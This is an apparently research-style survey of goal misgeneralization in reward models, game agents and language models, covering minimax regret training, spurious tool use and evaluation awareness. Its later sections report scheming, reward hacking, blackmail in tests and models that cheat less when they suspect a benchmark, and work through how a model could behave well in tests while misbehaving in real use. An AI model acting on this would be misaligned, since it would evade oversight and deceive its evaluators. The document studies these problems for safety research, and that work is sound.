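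Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 tests in which a reward model learned from one kind of instruction and then judged responses to another. Their main model, now old, had 30 billion parameters. After learning to judge answers to Python programming problems, it picked the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It also coped with harder problems and with puzzles unlike ordinary web text. Clymer and colleagues call these changes extreme, and a reader could easily conclude from the results that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows its instruction.

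They then wrote tests in which following the instruction leads to a different choice than pursuing some other goal. One instruction asks for an animal that barks and forbids a reply in capital letters, even though such a reply would earn $100. In cases like this, a model trained on ordinary instructions preferred the disobedient response, as if it were judging what a person who wanted the money would write. It also preferred correct answers when the instruction asked for wrong ones. Larger models did better on the extreme changes but, on average, no better on these tests.

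It is less clear what the reward model had learned instead. Its choices matched the rule "pick the more predictable text" on 70% of the test examples and were correct on only 66%. However, how often they matched was only weakly related to how well the rule worked on the training examples, so the model had probably not simply learned to prefer predictable text. Clymer and colleagues suggest it picked up on features common in web text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner.

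The best method tested for improving generalization still scored near chance or below it on 6 of the 15 hardest tests. Those 15 were chosen partly for being hard, so 6 in 15 is not an estimate of how often reward models fail in general.

Later work on newer models supports the same conclusion. In an experiment in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), correct responses in the training data tended to agree with the user. When that link changed in the test, an ordinary reward model's worst accuracy was 47%, about the same as a random model's, and with a different planted cue it was 31%. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that reward models trained on labels from a weaker model can look successful on data like their training data and then fail on other preference datasets. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes part of the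 problem to preference data too limited to separate the true reward function from wrong alternatives.

A model sometimes learns a broader preference than its training examples require. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models to prefer harmful advice in eight areas, including medicine, law and personal finance. The training data fitted "prefer harmful advice in these areas" and "prefer harmful responses" equally well. The models also preferred harmful responses to general questions, while a model trained the same way on a harmless preference did not. Language models that learned from the same examples showed the harmful preference much less.

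### Cheese and prior reading

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) changed a model's initial leaning and kept the training examples the same. The examples were chats in which an AI expresses preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. Before training on the chats, the researchers trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by pro-American values.

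Both copies then trained on the same cheese chats. The copy that had read about affordability went on to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Like the billion situations in the calculation, the chats fit both values equally well, so the prior reading determined which value the model learned. Models that did the reading but never saw the chats showed the values less strongly, so the chats strengthened whichever value the reading had introduced.

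This kind of influence may not last through long training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. Documents about well-behaved AI made no substantial difference in OpenAI's chat and agent tests. The two teams used different documents and models, and OpenAI describes its results as early.

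### Is the goal only in the eye of the observer?

All these cases describe a system's behaviour in terms of a goal, and one can object that the goal comes from the observer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this kind of description the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that we treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires because that helps us predict what it will do. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure a system's goal-directedness objectively, either by watching its behaviour or by searching its internal states.

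Shah and colleagues accept part of this. Their definition, inspired by Dennett, does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. But if any behaviour can count as pursuing some goal, the difference between a failure of goal and a failure of capability disappears. For example, an agent stuck in a corner could be pursuing the goal of staying there.

Langosco and colleagues answer with a formal test that compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ through an environment. One explanation is that an agent with some goal $R$ produced the path. The other is that it came from a device $d$, a fixed rule that reacts to its immediate input without aiming at anything. Each explanation averages over its possible goals or rules, weighted by how plausible they are in advance:

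$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over the paths it takes. Langosco and colleagues applied this definition to a 20 by 20 grid where each goal was to reach a particular square.

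| Simulated behaviour | Probability that an agent produced it |
|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorized path | 0.07 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The test separates the two kinds of failure here, but the researchers scripted these paths instead of taking them from trained networks. They acknowledge that sensible weights for possible goals are hard to choose and that the computation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. They did not apply the test to the CoinRun agent. The result also depends on which rules count as devices. On the grid, "go right whenever the square ahead is empty" is a device, but an agent with the goal of reaching the right-hand wall could also make a long run to the right.

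A more practical approach is to treat a goal as a hypothesis and test predictions that could fail. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right, which counts against reaching the wall as its goal.

The same experiment gives the objection some support. The agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies, and "the agent's goal" describes only the part that acts.

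Brown and Young provide better evidence that goals are more than a convenient way to describe behavior. They put agents into mazes, each with one of 276 pairs of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first. Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. Yet a single score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

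*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems improve, because a system with other goals may find good behaviour useful. If such a system recognizes a situation as a test, its behaviour there doesn't show which goals it has, however unusual the situation is.

A system's internal state may not expose the problem either. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made a mistake, probably because that state does not seem to represent the coin at all. If it doesn't, moving the coin leaves the state unchanged, so no measure of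 unfamiliarity based on it would single out levels where the coin has moved.

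## How rare can revealing situations be before training fails to correct the goal?

If a CoinRun agent does not recognize a moved coin as new, its designers have to include moved coins in training. The odds calculation suggests that three might be enough, but real training can need far more. The most direct evidence comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, where Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues combine two theorems with experiments on small mazes.

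### Why a proxy can count as nearly optimal

In the main example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner of the maze. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible reward for the intended goal by more than a fixed amount $C$. For example, if the cheese is on the far side of the maze, a mouse can go to the corner, stay there and earn nothing.

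The share of distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ in deployment, when the system is in use. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

Training rarely finds a perfect policy. Suppose it stops at some policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1, and write $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$ on levels drawn from the distribution $\Lambda$. Theorem 1 is that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that pursues the proxy perfectly and for which

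$$V(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad V(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C$$

The policy is good enough to pass in training, but in deployment it loses more than $\beta C$. It passes in training because it earns as much as the best policy on non-distinguishing levels and can lose at most the whole reward, which is 1, on distinguishing levels. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, so its average training reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best.

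Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 2% of the best return. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, half the allowed loss, so it counts as nearly optimal. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and the mouse loses more than 0.8 on each, it loses more than 0.72 on average.

A share of distinguishing levels above $\varepsilon$ does not rule out the proxy either if the penalty on each of those levels is mild. If following the proxy loses only 0.2 on each distinguishing level, the average loss in training is $0.2\alpha$, which stays within 2% until distinguishing levels make up 10% of training.

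The theorem proves that training could end with a policy that pursues the proxy, but it does not show that this is likely. A mouse that goes to the cheese passes the same test, and the theorem does not model which of the two policies a network tends to learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a similar lemma for agents trained in environments that are ambiguous between goals, which also proves only that the failure may occur.

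### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to replace the average with a worst case. The regret of a policy on a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best possible reward on that level and the reward the policy earns:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax regret training aims to minimize the policy's largest regret on any level. By Theorem 2, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of this optimum earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward in deployment, whatever mix of the levels deployment contains. This holds because a policy that acts optimally on every level has zero regret, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best reward on each level, and therefore at most $\varepsilon$ short on average.

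The corner-seeking mouse loses more than 0.8 when the cheese is elsewhere, so its worst-case regret is above 0.8 whether such levels make up 1% of training or one level in a billion. It therefore no longer passes a test that allows a regret of 0.02. Conversely, any policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every possible mix of levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret optimum.

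The method selects levels for high regret rather than low reward, and the difference matters because some mazes are unsolvable. In these, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so no policy earns any reward. When the researchers trained agents on the levels with the lowest reward, about 80% of the selected mazes were unsolvable in most runs, compared with about 18% in the usual mix. The resulting agents did badly even on levels with the cheese in the corner. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so a method that measures regret accurately does not select it.

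### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem covers only deployment situations that the level generator can produce, so designers need a generator that can produce levels that expose the proxy. They do not need to know the proxy in advance or recognize those levels. Shah and colleagues consider generating such levels a core difficulty, since many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. In one of their hypothetical examples, an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to schedule a user's social life learns the goal of booking restaurants, although the user wanted it to arrange meetings in whatever way suited them. A simulator written at that time probably would not have included a pandemic.

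The reward also has to be correct on distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function is more prone to error in these unusual situations.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the level. Suppose a prize is behind one of two identical doors and the agent can open only one. Choosing at random gives a regret of 0.5, and no policy has a better worst case. A policy that also loses 0.5 on unrelated levels by following a proxy has the same worst case, so it counts as optimal too. The theorem further assumes that training finds the level with the highest regret. If the selected level's regret is $\eta$ below the maximum, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \eta$.

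### Ordinary training in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on a 13 by 13 grid to test how training behaves in practice. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and included 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training drew its levels from a fixed mix. They then tested each agent on levels from the distinguishing generator.

| Game | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Proxy goal | Share ordinary training needed |
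|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese anywhere | reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | cheese and dish in the same square | cheese and dish apart | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, agents still did well on the usual levels. On distinguishing levels, they kept their skill but pursued the proxy, going to the corner or the dish or carrying more keys than they could use.

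Even a small share of revealing levels can be a large number. The reported settings imply that a run in either cheese game used about 1.6 million levels, so at a share of 1%, the mouse in the corner game saw roughly 15,000 mazes with the cheese in a random place. It still learned to go to the corner. Those mazes were inside the support of the training distribution, but only two or three of the 256 levels in each update were distinguishing, and the proxy earned full reward on all the others. A kind of situation can therefore be in the support, and even appear often, without shaping the goal.

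The thresholds depend on the length of training as well as the share of distinguishing levels. In the dish game, when one level in 1,000 was distinguishing, extending ordinary training beyond the usual 200 million steps gradually corrected the goal. This fits Theorem 1, because longer training should bring the policy closer to the optimum and so reduce $\varepsilon$. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

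Whether training corrects the goal also depends on the network's predisposition. In the main version of the dish game, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position once, which tilted the agent toward the dish. When they encoded each position once, ordinary training was fairly robust even with a small share of revealing situations. There is therefore no reason to expect the 1% and 10% figures from these games and networks to carry over to other systems.

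### Selecting levels by regret

The regret-based methods store 4,096 levels on which the agent's regret seems highest, and train on those. One, prioritized level replay, can reuse only levels that it has drawn from the usual mix. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the edited levels with high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variations of distinguishing levels but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

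In the corner game, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at much lower shares. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact regret, succeeding in all three games at every share above zero, down to one in 100,000. In the cheese games, a run at that share draws only about 16 distinguishing levels from the usual mix, but these were enough when training concentrated on them and their variations. Training failed with 15,000 distinguishing levels scattered among ordinary ones.

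Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible reward on each level, which is possible for few real tasks. The researchers could calculate it here because a program can solve these mazes. For keys and chests, the program compared 21,600 possible orders of collection per level.

The practical version uses the highest reward the agent has earned on a level as its estimate of the best possible reward. Every method that used this estimate failed when the share of revealing levels was low enough, and in the keys and chests game ACCEL did worse with it than ordinary training. This is probably because an agent seldom does well by chance on a level with few chests. If an agent has never opened more than one of the three chests on such a level, and now always opens one, its estimated regret is zero, although it could open two more. On a level with ten chests and three keys, an agent that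 once opened three chests and now averages two has an estimated regret of one. The method will therefore keep the ordinary level and discard the revealing one. ACCEL seems to have suffered more from this than prioritized level replay because its edits gave it more freedom to follow the wrong estimates. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

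Some agents trained with these methods still had blind spots. In tests with the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze, they failed at some positions but did well elsewhere. Training also took about twice as long (80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese games), because estimating regret requires playing extra levels.

Whether the generator could produce distinguishing levels mattered more than how often it did. In a further experiment, ACCEL's edits could move the cheese freely, and it learned the intended goal even when the usual mix contained no distinguishing levels.

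### Two results from CoinRun

CoinRun seems easier to correct than the mazes. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, and this greatly reduced the failure. Raising that share helped further. They tested no share between 0 and 2%, so a smaller one might have been enough.

Shah and colleagues changed the range of positions instead. They trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and the agents then collected coins placed anywhere in the level. This is encouraging, because most of the test positions were outside the support of the training distribution. But it doesn't show whether rare revealing levels would be enough, because they were common in training. The researchers varied the position in steps of 10%, so the coin was apparently short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels.

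The same approach worked less well in mazes, where the mice trained by Langosco and colleagues stopped heading for the corner only when the cheese's position varied over quite a large region. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a harder case, in which the cheese was away from the corner in only a small share of levels and always within a square region around the corner. Ordinary training failed for every size of region, while regret-based methods succeeded in some cases. The studies differ in their games, networks and amounts of training, so they do not show why CoinRun was easier.

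### Revealing examples for language models

Language-model agents can also learn a proxy for when to use tools. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a model that could search the web or run code on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematical ones. They attached an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a tag resembling a web index label, so searching when the question needed it and searching when the cue was present were nearly the same behaviour in training. On school mathematics problems, which do not need a search, the trained model searched 0.9% of the time without the tag and 40.1% with it.

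Adding mathematical questions with the tag to the training data might not have corrected this. Training rewarded only the final answer, and an unnecessary search often doesn't lower that reward. Accuracy on the school problems was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it. The two rules would therefore earn nearly the same training reward on such questions, and a regret-based method would be unlikely to select them. Theorem 2's assumption about correct rewards fails here.

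Yang and colleagues instead changed the reward, without adding new kinds of questions. They deducted 0.5 for every tool call that a second model judged unnecessary, and the effect of the tag disappeared. The penalty probably made some existing questions revealing, such as tagged factual questions that the model could answer from memory.

The failure also depended on what the model had learned to do. Adding tags that suggested programming to the mathematical questions caused little unnecessary use of code. The model had barely improved at mathematics during training, while its accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to 75%. Adding the programming tags to the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. The model therefore seems to have followed the proxy only when training had improved the relevant skill and the cue fitted the tool.

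Even a large share of good examples does not help if they fit both the intended goal and the unintended one. Researchers have proposed mixing in harmless data to cure a model of bad behaviour learned from flawed data. When Dubiński and colleagues combined insecure code with harmless chats, the chats hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it, and it came back when a prompt resembled the code. The chats looked nothing like code, so however many there were, they fitted "always answer well" and "answer well unless the prompt looks like code" equally closely.

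Similarly, a small fine-tuning set may contain no example that separates the intended rule from plausible alternatives. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) proposes adding a written description of the task as a further training signal. This helps only if someone can state the intended rule in advance.

A model can learn rare examples better than their frequency alone would suggest. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) assumes in its analysis that a model learns each context at a rate proportional to how often it appears, which would leave rare contexts badly learned. The paper notes that real data depart from this assumption because similar contexts share structure, so a model can use what it learned from common contexts to predict a rare one. On this view, a model is more likely to learn a rare revealing situation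 if it resembles common ones in the respects that matter.

### Corrections that come late

Theorem 1 assumes a fixed mix of training situations, but revealing ones may also appear only after a system has learned the proxy. Shah and colleagues show this with an agent that earns rewards by chopping trees and never stops learning. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the intended goal is to chop sustainably. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward, so the proxy "chop as fast as possible" fitted its experience as well as the intended goal did. The two goals diverged only once the agent was skilled enough to cut down every tree, which it did in most copies of the game. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave trees standing. In versions where trees could not grow back from nothing, it had no way to recover.

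Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, studied late correction in language models. They trained ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems rewritten as multiple-choice questions. The correct answer was always option A, so solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same reward. On test questions with shuffled answers, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The same model trained on shuffled answers got 82% right. Some models were less affected, including the larger ones in the Qwen2.5 family.

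Many of the affected models could still work out correct answers. On 66% of all test questions, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote reasoning that supported the correct answer but then chose a wrong option, according to another model that judged the reasoning. The figure was 19% under a simpler check that compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one.

The researchers then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with the answers shuffled, so that about three quarters of the questions distinguished the two goals. That is a far higher share than the mazes needed, but it came after the models had learned the proxy. Some models returned to normal. Others kept choosing A too often, sometimes mainly on questions unlike those in training. Two of the three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84% of 50 general-knowledge questions, compared with 24%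 to 32% for copies trained on shuffled answers from the start. Longer correction might have worked better, and 50 questions is a small test. Mishra and colleagues tested no share between zero and that of the fully shuffled version, so the experiment does not give a threshold comparable to those for the mazes.

Late correction may be harder partly because an agent's existing goal can keep it from learning a new one, if the old goal still earns the reward. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, when the goal objects in two stages of training shared a feature, such as their shape, the agents came to value that feature more. They valued the second object's new feature much less than agents did when the two objects had nothing in common.

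## Are rare, high-stakes situations just new combinations of familiar elements?

Designers can correct a model's goal only in situations that come up in training, and the situations that worry them most may never come up there. Suppose an AI agent handles a company's email and payments. It reads a message showing that its manager steals from customers, and it notices that its actions are no longer being logged, though it still has access to every account. Its training almost certainly never contained this combination, but may well have contained dishonest managers, failed logging and access to accounts, each in other settings.

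This suggests a hopeful argument. Rare, high-stakes situations consist of familiar elements, and networks handle new combinations of familiar elements once training has covered enough combinations. So a system that behaves well in many varied training situations should also behave well in the rare ones.

### The case for hope

Training need not cover a large share of all situations for this to work. Suppose a situation has ten factors with ten values each, which makes ten billion situations, and we want to know how good a certain action, such as alerting the bank, would be in each. If every factor contributes separately, the answers depend on one baseline and nine differences per factor. That is 91 numbers, and 91 well-chosen situations determine them all. If the effect of one factor can depend on another, each pair of factors adds 9 × 9 more numbers. When up to $k$ factors interact, the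 total is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{10}{j}\, 9^j$$

| How many factors can interact | Well-chosen situations needed |
|---|---|
| none (each contributes separately) | 91 |
| two | 3,736 |
| three | 91,216 |
| all ten | 10,000,000,000 |

If good conduct depends on only a few interacting factors, a tiny sample of situations can be enough to determine it. Some experiments are consistent with this. After training on 24 of 32 combinations of shape and colour, Sethi and colleagues' models drew the other eight, and randomizing the coin's position in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the pursuit of the wrong goal.

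The closest published argument is AI Optimists' 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goal and behaves well in training only to avoid correction. Some researchers expect scheming because many different goals would lead a system to scheme, while few would lead it to behave well for the intended reasons. The essay replies that the same reasoning would imply that networks never generalize. In its example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that fit those 992 answers has about 430 million digits, and almost none of these functions gives correct sums on the other problems, yet networks do generalize to new problems.

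The essay's example is a good case of recombination, though the essay does not discuss combinations. If the 992 problems are a random selection, each of the 100 pairs of digits that can share a column appears about ten times in that column, so nearly every new problem is a new arrangement of familiar columns. Networks could also have learned something worse. Researchers have deliberately produced networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data, and the parameters of these networks are usually close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

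The new addition problems were in distribution, however, since they came from the same source as the training problems. CoinRun agents also did well on new levels from the same source as their training levels, even though they had learned the wrong goal. The essay makes a good case that the number of possible goals is, by itself, weak evidence about which one a network will learn, but that doesn't mean the network will learn the intended one. According to one comment on the essay, the simplest goal that fits the training data need not be the one designers want. Another commenter notes that CoinRun agents trained on levels with a moved coin learned to collect it, though astronomically many strange goals would also have fitted those levels.

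AI Optimists put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They also concede that which learned patterns of behaviour prevail in different out-of-distribution situations is a major open question. On their account, training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter. That standard is reasonable for most purposes, but it leaves out rare, high-stakes situations.

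### Elements that training cannot supply

The counts in the table assume that every value of every factor appears in training. If a value never appears, its contribution stays unknown, no matter how many training situations contain the other values.

A real chance to act unchecked may be such a value. Developers control the training environment, so an agent there can't empty a real customer's account. They can simulate the opportunity, and training on the simulation should be enough if the system can't tell it from reality. If the system can tell, every situation has one more factor, "simulated or real", and training contains only one of its two values. The rules "behave well" and "behave well when the situation looks simulated" then earn the same reward in every training situation, just as "red shapes" and "red squares" did for the robot that never saw a red circle.

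The missing element can also be an ability. Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent met the situation that exposed its goal only after it became skilled enough to cut down every tree. A language model may gain tools or permissions after training. The world also changes, so a system can meet things that did not exist during its training. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) concludes that no training pipeline will cover every situation a robot may encounter.

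A value missing from the training data can also disturb how a network handles familiar values. When Sethi and colleagues had their model draw familiar shapes at an out-of-range position, the shapes came out deformed. Nobody has shown that a model's conduct breaks down in the same way.

### How well models recognize tests

Recent measurements suggest that models can detect the factor "simulated or real". In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, chosen to suit that model, about whether the transcript was a test. They used AUC to score how well the answers separated the two kinds of transcript.

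| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Four models with downloadable weights scored between 0.78 and 0.81. In all three families in the table, the newest model was the best.

These figures measure what models can do when asked, so they don't show how often models think about tests unprompted. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's traffic. In a separate comparison of conversations from real use, all the models rated those with replies from Claude as more lifelike than those with replies from GPT or Gemini, and the identity of the replying model explained about 11% of the variation in the scores.

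A system that tells tests from real situations with an AUC below 0.9 could still make good use of that ability by acting only when it is fairly sure. Suppose its impressions of how real a situation seems follow two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real situations, with an AUC of 0.88. If it misbehaves only when a situation seems more real than 99% of tests, it will misbehave in 1% of tests and about 25% of real situations. Testers who looked at enough cases would notice the 1%, but it would barely change an average score. By the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training that stops within 1% of the best reward could also let such a system through.

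Evidence of what models do without being asked is more recent and less complete. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, and that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of test awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and said the model does not always put these thoughts into words.

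Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a substantive choice, in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so the 43% could reflect mostly harmless choices or an important difference in conduct.

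*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured a change in behaviour. Two Claude models worked in an environment that tempts a model to cheat on its task. In some runs, the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
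|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 also cheated at a rate of about 0% in almost all the other environments that peralice's group built to tempt models. It did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws. We would expect this pattern from a model that behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. But the work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Peralice also later withdrew a title that described the model as paranoid. Another limitation is that telling a model it is in a test differs from letting it find out.

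### Does skill at recombining carry over to good conduct?

Most experiments on new combinations test whether a network can recognize or draw something, or apply a sequence of known operations. In the drawing tasks, each element had its own correct answer, since a red object is red whatever its shape. In a high-stakes situation, the right action often depends on the elements jointly. Sending customer records to an outside address may be right if the address belongs to an auditor and wrong if it belongs to a thief posing as one. Lippl and Stachenfeld's teammate task shows that a network that adds up the contributions of an input's parts fails on some joint rules, however many examples it has seen. CLIP's success at finding photos of new combinations of objects is therefore little evidence about such cases.

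Safe behavior also seems to generalize less well than ability. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate a teacher that either ignored safety or took it into account. In one setting, the agent flew a simulated quadcopter to a target. In the other, a language model with about a billion parameters worked in customer-records software, where the safe teacher would, for example, warn the user about an invalid email address before continuing. They then measured how far the agent's actions differed from its teacher's in the same situation.

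| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer records | ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer records | follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The language model imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks. On new tasks, its error hardly changed when it imitated the teacher that ignored safety, but rose by more than half when it imitated the safe teacher.

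Slutzky and colleagues explain this by how abruptly the right action changes with the task. A quadcopter that ignores obstacles can fly straight to its target, so moving the target slightly changes the route slightly. If it must avoid an obstacle, the same small move can switch the best route from one side to the other. The Lipschitz constant of a rule measures this abruptness: it is the largest change in output per unit of change in input. For a simple class of control problems, they prove that

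$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,(2 + 4\lVert B\rVert^2 \lVert R^{-1}\rVert)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here $K$ is the rule that assigns the best controller to each task, $A$ describes how strongly the system's state carries over from one moment to the next, $B$ how strongly actions affect it, and $R$ how heavily actions are penalized. The number $\alpha$ is at most 1 and depends on how $A$, $B$ and $R$ are aligned. Since the bracket is at least 2, the fraction can exceed 1 only if $\lVert A\rVert$ is below one half. The theorem therefore guarantees that the safe rule is more abrupt only for systems that quickly settle down by themselves. In the researchers' simulations, the safe rule was also more abrupt where the theorem gives no guarantee.

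These experiments measure difference from a teacher, not harm, and they cover only imitation learning. More hopefully, Kutasov and colleagues nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in tests with tools by training it on chats with ethical advice. But training on other kinds of chat had left the model willing to blackmail, so which conduct carries over depends heavily on what the examples teach.

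### When two aims conflict for the first time

Suppose the agent with access to the accounts learned to keep its employer's secrets in some tasks and to protect customers in others. If it can't do both in a new situation, its behavior in those earlier tasks doesn't settle which aim should take priority.

Brown and Young trained maze agents first to reach one object and later to reach another. The agents faced a simple version of this problem when they had to choose between two objects, and their first goal still influenced the choice. To predict the choices from the training history, Brown and Young gave every colour and shape a value and scored each object by the sum of its two values. In their model, each stage of training raises the values of the goal's colour and shape until the goal's score reaches a fixed level.

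For example, suppose that level is 4, all values start at zero, and the agent learns all colours and shapes equally easily. Each stage then splits the missing score evenly between the goal's colour and its shape.

| | Red | Cross | Ring | Score of a red cross | Score of a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After further training on a red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

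The red ring needed only 2 more points because the agent already valued red. If the agent meets both objects, it chooses the red cross with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, because the cross scores one point higher. It therefore prefers its old goal to its latest one. If we reverse the order of training, it prefers the ring. The agent was never rewarded for choosing between the two objects in either case.

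This model describes each agent with ten values, although the agents' networks had 4.8 million parameters. It predicted the agents' choices better than a version that considered only the last stage of training, and when fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order usually matters less than in the example. All the agents shared one network design and lived in simple mazes, but the results are still good evidence that a system can resolve a new conflict consistently, in a way that its training history explains and its designers did not choose.

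### Teaching priorities and simulating the rare cases

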